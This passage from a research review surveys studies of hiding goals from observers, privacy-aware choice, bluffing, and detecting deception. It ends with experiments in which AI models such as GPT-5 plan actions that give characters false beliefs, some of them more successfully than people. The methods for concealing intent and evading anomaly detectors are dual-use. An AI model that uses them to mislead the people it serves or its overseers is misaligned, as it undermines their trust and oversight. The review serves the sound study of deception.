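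The simulated observer starts with 2,000 random guesses about where the goal is, how large it is and when the vehicle should arrive. From each guess, the observer predicts the vehicle's next position, assuming the vehicle is steadily approaching that goal. It then gives more weight to guesses that fit the measured position. When only a few guesses carry most of the weight, it copies those and replaces the rest with new random ones. The weight shifts to accurate guesses faster when the vehicle approaches its goal more steadily.

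An agent that climbs column 4 of the grid makes steady progress while hiding L. In open country, however, an observer considering thousands of possible goals can quickly rule out most of them, because straight paths to different goals soon diverge.

To slow the observer down, Wang and colleagues' controller aims between two points. One is the next point on the planned path. The other is in the middle of the positions that the observer's guesses predict, where a sighting should do least to favour one guess over another. The controller can give this second point only limited weight, because the vehicle must stay within a permitted distance of its path:

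```
largest weight on concealment =
    ( permitted distance from the path − possible drift in one time step )
    / distance between the two points
```

For example, if the permitted distance is 3 metres, the possible drift is 0.05 metres and the points are 10 metres apart, concealment can have a weight of at most 0.295. Sometimes concealment needs more weight than this, and the controller has to give up one aim or the other.

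Wang and colleagues simulated a 75-second trip of about 53 metres under two policies for such conflicts. The table shows the share of time each policy missed each requirement.

| Policy | Observer too close to the truth | Vehicle too far from its path |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment first | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Path first | 8.2% | 0% |

Putting concealment first reduced the vehicle's exposure by only about 1 percentage point, even though it strayed too far from its path for about a twentieth of the trip. The researchers tested this in one scenario and give no comparable figure for a vehicle that doesn't try to hide. They also leave open whether strict stability always makes concealment impossible. The simulation is better evidence that stability and concealment conflict than of how severe the conflict usually is.

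An agent that puts more effort into deception may give itself away. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) studies an agent that adds misleading movements to a standard linear-quadratic controller. Stronger deception left less effort for the main task. In its experiments, the observer had enough evidence to conclude that the agent was being deceptive once the deception strength reached about 0.2.

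### What choices reveal once people care about the inference

The credibility calculation requires some idea of what a false belief is worth to the agent. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) ask what an observer can learn without knowing this. In their example, Alice knows that someone is monitoring which of three political blogs she reads. She likes blog a best but reads blog b to hide her political views.

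In Cummings and colleagues' model, Alice expects the observer to conclude that she prefers whatever she chooses to everything else on the menu. She therefore ranks pairs, each made up of an item and the conclusions the observer will draw if she chooses it. The model rests on two assumptions about this ranking. For any item, Alice prefers to reveal less. And if she prefers one item to another when both reveal the same things, she prefers it whatever those things are.

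Cummings and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, any set of choices is compatible with any underlying ranking of the items, so the observer can't narrow down the possible rankings even by designing the menus itself. In many economic models, such assumptions would rule out a lot of behaviour.

Every choice from a menu reveals the same number of comparisons, but different ones. On the grid, going to L reveals "L over R" and going to R reveals "R over L". Neither reveals less, so we can't tell from the assumption that Alice prefers to reveal less which she would mind more. An agent that goes to R may prefer R, or it may prefer L and want to keep that private.

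The result also holds if Alice expects a more sophisticated observer. If she avoids blog a, the observer may guess that she is hiding something, and she may want to hide that too. Cummings and colleagues allow any number of layers of this reasoning and reach the same conclusion. They suggest this is one reason companies and intelligence agencies might prefer to monitor people secretly, since people who don't know they are being observed have no reason to adjust their choices.

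This result is about what choices can rule out, not what is likely. An observer can still learn from Alice's choice if they already have good reason to think that most people don't mind others knowing which blogs they read, but that reason must come from something other than her choices.

To make the choices themselves informative, Cummings and colleagues add a stronger assumption, that privacy concerns add up:

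```
value of choosing x = u(x) − sum of v(x, y) over every rejected option y
```

Here u(x) is how much the person likes x, and v(x, y) is how much they mind revealing that they prefer x to y. An observer can now find choices that the model can't explain. The proof uses six choices among four options, which could be the destinations L, R, M (at the top of column 4) and N (halfway up the left edge). Each row of the table compares a choice between two destinations with the choice made after N is added.

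| Two destinations | Choice | Choice with N added | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | L | R | The agent minds revealing "L over N" more than "R over N" |
| R and M | R | M | The agent minds revealing "R over N" more than "M over N" |
| M and L | M | L | The agent minds revealing "M over N" more than "L over N" |

The three implications form a circle, so they can't all be true. Checking for such circles is a fairly simple test, but some choices that the model can't explain will pass it. An exact test turns every choice into inequalities and checks whether any values of u and v satisfy them all. The list of inequalities can be impractically long, so Cummings and colleagues expect the simpler test to be more useful.

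Choices that pass the tests may still leave the preference uncertain. Suppose an agent values L at 10 and R at 8, and the privacy cost is 5 for revealing "L over R" and 1 for revealing "R over L". It chooses R, because 8 − 1 = 7 is more than 10 − 5 = 5. If the observer knew that neither privacy cost could exceed 1, it could conclude from the same choice that the agent likes L better by less than 1, if at all. Similarly, a limit on V makes column 7 credible on the grid.

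### A buyer who misleads and a seller who stops believing

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, examine the limits of such reasoning when the observer also adapts. A simulated buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and consumes it. The seller knows how far the buyer is from each item, sees which one the buyer chooses, and sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer purchases one of the two. The buyer's values for the two items add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices.

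The researchers use nested reasoning, in which each player assumes the other thinks one level less deeply. The labels in the table are descriptive names for their five levels.

| Player | Assumes it is facing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | Nobody | Chooses the best item for its distance |
| Trusting seller | A naive buyer | Infers the buyer's values and sets prices to match |
| Bluffing buyer | A trusting seller | Chooses partly to get lower prices later |
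| Sceptical seller | A bluffing buyer | Discounts choices that a bluffer would make |
| Second-level bluffer | A sceptical seller | Looks for bluffs that still work |

If a naive buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the trusting seller infers that the buyer values it at 8 or more and charges slightly less than 8. The bluffing buyer expects this. Suppose it values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. Getting the orange yields 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, and getting the apple yields 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The buyer can therefore hide its preference for oranges by taking the apple, which lowers its first-round payoff by only 1 and avoids a price of almost 9 in the second round.

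When the apple was within about 2 steps, the bluffing buyer chose it no matter how little it liked apples. When the apple was 7 steps away, the buyer was more likely to choose it than the orange only if it valued the apple at about 7.5 or more. The trusting seller assumed that this threshold was 7.

Alon and colleagues measure the effect with mutual information, the average amount by which seeing a choice reduces uncertainty about the buyer's values. It fell considerably when the buyer bluffed, especially when one item was close. The buyer was programmed only to maximise its total reward, and hiding its preferences was a good way to do this.

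The sceptical seller responded much as the credibility condition suggests. When the apple was very close, the seller ignored the buyer's choice of it because a bluffer would have chosen it anyway. As the distance to the apple increased, the seller raised the apple's price, but more slowly than the trusting seller did. If the buyer chose the more distant item, the sceptical seller took this as strong evidence that the buyer really liked it.

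This meant the second-level bluffer could do little more to deceive. It managed only small bluffs, mainly when the items were at similar distances, and otherwise behaved much like the first bluffer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in simple settings like this one. Each extra level is also much harder to compute.

Unlike players in an equilibrium, each of these players is certain how deeply the other thinks, and may be wrong. A sceptical seller that meets a naive buyer will dismiss the buyer's honest choices as bluffs. Alon and colleagues cite their related work on a repeated game, in which misplaced deep reasoning led agents to stop trusting each other and lose reward.

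### Noticing deception without understanding it

An observer that can't reason as deeply as the agent may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea in a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing.

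The receiver considers three kinds of sender, one that makes random offers and two that try to keep as much as they can. A selfish sender may improve its offers after a rejection, but a random one won't, so the receiver accepts anything from a sender it believes to be random. A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which a selfish sender would be unlikely to make, and then offering very little. The low offers don't expose it, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. The sophisticated sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

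On the grid, an agent could try something similar by taking a few pointless steps at the start. An observer who concluded the agent was wandering at random would learn nothing from the rest of its route.

The researchers' defence adds two checks. First, the receiver checks whether the offers look typical of each kind of sender. One way is to run the list of offers through a file-compression program, because a repetitive list shrinks more than a random one. Second, the receiver checks whether its own total earnings are plausible for that kind of sender. If the behaviour fits none of the three kinds of sender, the receiver rejects every further offer, which reduces both sides' earnings.

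This defence works because of the threat. The sophisticated sender can predict when the alarm will go off, so it has to vary its offers and make some more generous. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but gained less from it.

Being too suspicious also reduced the receiver's earnings. With strict settings, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and refused offers that would have benefited it. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no defence. A fairer split can therefore leave the receiver with less money. No setting was best against every sender.

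The alarm shows only that the receiver's model doesn't fit the behaviour, and deception is one possible reason. Alon and colleagues note that mistaken priors, a modelling error or an innocent mistake could also set it off, and they compare the resulting overreaction to paranoia. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the behaviour fits the model, so that the receiver could respond less drastically to weak evidence.

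## How people and AI models plan and read such routes

The buyers and bargainers in those simulations reason only as deeply as their programmers allow. Researchers studying people have to find out whether actors shape their behaviour for an observer, and whether observers take this into account. The user studies of legible robots leave much of this unanswered, because a program or a designer chose the robot's movements and observers had little reason to distrust them.

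### Recognising that a movement is meant for an observer

An observer has to notice signalling before they can allow for it. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how people tell a communicative movement, such as a wave, from an ordinary one, such as reaching for a cup. They proposed that people look for an ordinary goal, such as a place to reach or an object to move, and conclude that the movement is meant to communicate if it quickly rules out every such goal.

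In the first of seven studies, 60 people (half of them in a replication) watched a dot that represented a person walking, as seen from above. They rated how likely it was that the walker was trying to communicate with someone overhead. The 23 paths ranged from straight lines to loops and repeated back-and-forth movements. The more a path deviated from the shortest one, the higher people rated it, with a correlation of 0.80 in the original study and 0.87 in the replication. In the second study, repeating a movement more times also raised the ratings.

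The simple route formula can't produce this result, because wasted steps cancel out. Royka and colleagues' model adds up how likely the movement is under every ordinary goal. Suppose an agent at S steps left and back three times. With k = 1, these six wasted steps have a weight about 400 times smaller than six steps along a shortest route, whichever goal the agent has. This lowers the total, so communication becomes a better explanation. Communication plays the same role here as the catch-all hypothesis of Sreedharan and colleagues, except that it is a specific explanation.

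The third study tested whether people were reacting only to the shape of the path. The same paths appeared either in open space or among borders that gave the walker an ordinary reason to move that way. The average rating was 4.6 out of 7 in open space and 3.0 with the borders, and the replication found a similar drop.

People may also have chosen communication because they couldn't think of another explanation. To test this, the researchers asked other participants to explain the paths in a setting where communication was unlikely. Stranger paths were not significantly harder to explain, but the correlation was higher in the replication (0.38) than in the original study (0.10), so the lack of another explanation may account for a small part of the effect.

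The later studies showed 59 people in the US and 59 Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, videos of a woman making hand movements, such as wiping her hands. In some versions, she made the movement away from its usual place and repeated it three times. After these versions, US participants inferred that someone else was in the room in 95% of trials, and Tsimane' participants did so in 79%. After the ordinary versions, US participants judged that she was alone in 75% of trials, and Tsimane' participants in 68%. Separate ratings of how weird or familiar the movements looked did not follow the same pattern as ratings of how communicative they were.

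These results are good evidence that people can recognise an unfamiliar gesture as a signal. But participants judged whether a movement was communicative, not what it meant. In the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, people might therefore think the agent that kept stepping in and out of view was signalling, but not know which goal it had. Royka and colleagues contrast such movements with a slightly exaggerated reach, which still ends at an ordinary goal and helps observers tell which one.

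People can also use an ordinary goal as cover. Royka and colleagues cite ethnographic accounts of people who make an offensive gesture while appearing to scratch an eye, so they can deny making it.

### Wanting either goal and committing to one

An agent that climbs column 4 of the grid may be hiding its goal, or it may not have chosen one yet. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (*Intention beyond desire*, 2023) distinguish between wanting two goals equally and committing to one of them. An agent without a commitment compares the two goals again at every step and heads for whichever is now easier to reach. An agent committed to L tends to keep going there even if R becomes the better choice.

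On the grid, left, up and right are equally good first moves for an agent that would accept either goal. If it picks among the best moves at random, it has a 1 in 27 chance of still being in column 4 after three steps. A longer climb therefore suggests that something other than chance is keeping the agent there, but it could be either secrecy or indecision.

To test for commitment, the researchers asked 50 students to move a figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that each step had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random drift. In the last of ten trials, the drift was not random. The first time a student tried to move towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program moved the figure the opposite way instead, which left the other restaurant closer. On our grid, this would be like trying to step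 left from (4,5) but landing on (5,5), where L is 6 steps away and R is 4.

Of the 50 students, 35 (70%) still went to the restaurant they had originally chosen, while none of the 50 simulated agents that only maximised expected reward did so. Students who revealed their choice later were more likely to stick to it. In another experiment, people reached crossroads where one path led to a single destination and an equally short one kept both destinations open. They tended to avoid the path that kept both open.

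Once a person has revealed a choice, an observer may find their next moves easier to predict than a reward-maximising model implies. But the observer may also be trying to infer a goal before the person has chosen one.

### Choosing beside another player

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the restaurant game in four social settings, with 50 participants in each. Some played alone in a private room. Others shared a screen with a second player, either a real person or a program they believed was a person. In the fourth setting, participants played alone while someone sat diagonally behind them reading a book.

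The table shows how many people kept their original goal after the deliberate drift and how many steps they wasted in the first nine trials. The last column shows whether they revealed their choice later than people who played alone.

| Setting | Kept original goal | Wasted steps per trial | Later to reveal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 0.51 | – |
| Beside a program | 88% | 1.67 | Slightly |
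| Beside a person | 92% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Someone reading in the room | 86% | 0.53 | No |

The researchers told the paired players that their tasks were independent and that both could go to the same destination. Players still ended up at a different destination from their partner in 70% of trials with the program and 66% with another person, compared with the 50% expected from independent choices. The program ignored the human player, so the person made all the adjustments in those trials.

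People seem to have inferred the program's goal from its route and given way to it. When the program was the first to move towards one destination and away from the other, people went to the other one in 71% of trials. When the person revealed a choice first, the figure was 55%, which is not significantly different from chance, but this happened in only 29 of the 500 trials. The game gave people no reason to suspect that the other player's moves were misleading.

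The researchers used the inverse-planning observer of Baker and colleagues to measure when players revealed their own choice. From 13% to 93% of the way through the journey, the observer gave a player's eventual destination a lower probability if the player was beside another person than if the player was alone. For players beside the program, the gap lasted only from 20% to 47% of the way and was tiny (an effect size of 0.004, compared with 0.48 beside a person). Players who had someone reading in the room did not differ significantly from solo players.

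Cheng and colleagues suggest that players kept their options open while they silently negotiated who would go where. The delay could be a natural form of dissimulation, but it doesn't show that anyone was trying to hide a goal, because a player waiting to see where the other would go would also put off choosing. The measure is also based on the destination the player finally reached, so someone who set off towards one restaurant, then gave way and went to another, would appear slow to reveal a choice.

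The person reading in the room was told not to observe the participant, so their presence is a weak test of the effect of being watched. The study suggests that company alone doesn't delay a choice, but it doesn't show what would happen if a passive onlooker followed every move on the screen. People were more likely to stick to their original goal when they had company, perhaps because abandoning it in public felt wrong. These comparisons are across separate experiments, so other differences between the sessions could also have contributed.

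### Weighing what the audience believes

People chose between routes more deliberately in *Taking others for granted* (Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, 2025). Each of the 99 participants played someone who was on the way to a work meeting and had been asked by another character to deliver an item. The other character could see which of three roads the participant took, but the middle road left it unclear whether the item would arrive.

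| Route | Delivers the item? | What the character learns | Arrival at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road | Yes | Item delivered | Very late |
| Middle road, with delivery | Yes | Nothing certain | Late |
| Middle road, without delivery | No | Nothing certain | Slightly late |
| Short road | No | Item not delivered | On time |

In the researchers' model, people weigh their own reward, the character's reward and the impression they will make:

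```
value of a route = a × own reward
                   + b × character's reward
                   − d × gap between the character's resulting belief
                         and the belief the person wants it to have
```

The weights a, b and d vary from person to person. The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The belief concerns how much the person cares about the character.

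The model predicts that people will do less to make a good impression if the character already trusts them, is unlikely to change its mind, or can't see them. In the grid example, a step changes an observer's belief less when the observer is already nearly certain. With k = 1, one step left raises the probability of L from 0.5 to 0.88 for an undecided observer, but only from 0.01 to 0.07 for one who is 99% sure of R, and by less than 0.01 for one who is 99% sure of L.

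Participants behaved largely as predicted. They delivered the item 50% of the time when the character trusted them, 79% when its trust was moderate and 77% when it was low. They delivered it 79% of the time to characters whose opinions changed easily, 69% to more certain ones and 63% to those who never changed their minds. Participants also chose routes that got them to work earlier when the character was absent and could not see the route.

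The full model explained 62% of the variation in choices, compared with 25% for a version that left out the impression. The fit differed between two groups of about equal size. One group responded to trust but hardly to certainty, and the model explained 76% of the variation in its choices. The other group also responded to certainty, especially by making less effort for distrustful characters who would not change their minds, but the model explained only 22% of the variation in its choices. So the evidence that people consider how easily an audience can be swayed comes mainly from the group that the model fits poorly.

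The results have other possible explanations. The characters showed trust through happy or unhappy faces, so participants may have wanted to cheer a character up rather than earn its trust. Participants also practised for five simulated days with each version of a character and saw how it reacted, so they could have learned which route worked without reasoning about beliefs. Their choices also didn't affect their pay. The study is still useful for route planning because it suggests that people don't signal to every observer equally. A planner that always maximises legibility would try just as hard to signal its goal to an observer who already knows it as to one who doesn't.

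### Leaving and reading misleading traces

In *Leave a trace* (Teo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the observer sees only one trace of the route. One of two flatmates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back to their room. A detective then has to use the location of the crumbs to work out who took the snack.

Suppose the fridge is at S on the grid and the flatmates' rooms are at L and R. The thief lives at L and is equally likely to drop a crumb in any cell they enter. A naive detective assumes both flatmates take shortest routes, and so treats a crumb left of column 4 as evidence for L, a crumb right of it as evidence for R, and a crumb in column 4 as evidence for neither. The table shows how likely each result is.

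| Route to L | Steps | Points to L | Points to neither | Points to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Up first | 10 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One right first | 12 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| R first | 18 | 22% | 6% | 72% |

A longer route can help the thief by leaving crumbs where they incriminate the other flatmate and by making the last few cells near L a smaller share of the route. Teo and colleagues model a sophisticated suspect who weighs the length of the route against the probability that a naive detective will accuse the suspect. Their sophisticated detective expects suspects to make this trade-off.

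In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes through nine apartments. Half were fetching a snack, and the other half were stealing one and wanted to avoid leaving incriminating crumbs. The thieves' return routes were about 2 tiles longer on average than the honest group's, a smaller difference than the 4.5 tiles the model predicted. Their routes to the fridge, where no crumbs would fall, were about the same length as the honest group's.

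In the second experiment, another 100 people judged which of two flatmates had taken the snack in 27 scenes. Half knew that the suspects might have tried to mislead them. On a scale from −50 (certain it was one flatmate) to 50 (certain it was the other), this half's answers were about 10 points closer to the middle than the other half's. They allowed for deception mostly by becoming less certain. People who were warned about hidden destinations in the earlier trial were also unsure.

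The sophisticated-detective model predicted these answers well, with a correlation of 0.93. But a simple rule based on each flatmate's distance from the fridge and the crumbs did slightly better, at 0.95, and also on a measure that penalises extra parameters. A model that assumed suspects choose routes at random did about as well as the sophisticated one. People may therefore have used distance and general caution instead of working out how a thief would plan.

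Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but struggle to reason about them. The conclusion about planning is better supported, although the study compared people's routes with a model and did not test how often those routes fooled another person. The conclusion about reasoning is less clear because it is sensible for people playing detective to be less certain when a suspect may have planted the evidence, and the study did not measure how often they identified the real thief.

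The detectives also faced no penalty for being wrong. *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2023) treats lying and detecting lies as related problems, in which liars estimate their chance of being caught and receivers infer whether and how someone would lie. Teo and colleagues note that what accusers stood to lose affected both liars and receivers in such work, so detectives might reason more carefully if mistakes were penalized.

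### AI models that arrange what others believe

Teo and colleagues gave both tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Only 28% of its answers as a suspect were valid routes, and these routes were not longer when it was supposed to avoid blame. A newer model did much better in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without talking to anyone.

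For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved what one character believed about another's beliefs. Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Forty people each did 15 tasks in a drag-and-drop version.

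The researchers also tested whether the models could answer questions about beliefs in stories with the same structure. The table gives the share of tasks each completed.

| | Creating only true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions about false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
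| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 did much better than the human group at creating false beliefs but not at creating true ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, created true beliefs almost as often as GPT-5 did but never succeeded at a false-belief task. Creating true beliefs seems to require much less planning, since a character who sees everything will believe the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models could usually answer questions about beliefs but were much worse at planning how to create them.

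The comparison with people has some limits. The human participants had passed two practice tasks but were not experts, and they used a different interface because people did badly with a text version in a pilot. GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base. Still, a gap of 25 percentage points is large. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better.

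A summary of the study by Slater and colleagues calls it modestly reassuring that false beliefs are harder to create. This is less reassuring for GPT-5, whose success rate fell by only 8 points between the two kinds of task, compared with 34 points for the human group.

As in route choice under partial observability, the model has to plan what each observer will see and act while that observer is elsewhere. But the observers in this test believe only what they witness and don't infer why someone moved the laptop. They also go wherever the model sends them, and the model doesn't have to weigh extra travel against the benefit of deception. The test is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 can plan around what others see, but it doesn't show whether the model can mislead an observer who infers goals from actions.

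*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) comes closer to route choice. The study tested 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, and only one agent knows which box contains a reward. That agent has to guide its partner to the box or, in the competitive version, keep the partner away from it. The partner can see the agent's movement, gaze and facial expression, and the two speak in three of the ten rounds. At the end, the box nearest the partner opens.

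In half of each model's 200 trials, the informed agent was instructed to consider and influence what its partner believed. This did not reliably change how often the outcome matched the agent's aim. Many models moved or looked in directions that gave no consistent clue, and several tended to choose the same box regardless of what the other agent did.

Some models gave clear cues. InternVL 14B, for example, moved and looked towards the reward when cooperating, but the partner's final choice was almost unrelated to these cues. Qwen3-VL 4B headed for the reward in both competitive conditions, scoring 0.82 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 means always moving towards it, so it tended to reveal the location even when instructed to mislead.

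Only PCM-LLM, a system with a separate component for modelling beliefs, succeeded in all conditions. When it tried to deceive its partner, the partner tended to choose the box that PCM-LLM's gaze and movement did not indicate, which Yan and colleagues interpret as successful deception. But PCM-LLM still mostly moved and looked towards the reward, so its words or facial expressions may have misled the partner more than its route did.

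Yan and colleagues measured sending and reading cues separately, which can show where an exchange fails. Their study included no human participants and tested only small open vision-language models, with at most 15 billion parameters, so its results are not evidence about the most capable systems. They don't contradict the GPT-5 result, because the partner in this study has to interpret ambiguous behaviour, while the characters in Slater and colleagues' test simply believe what they see.
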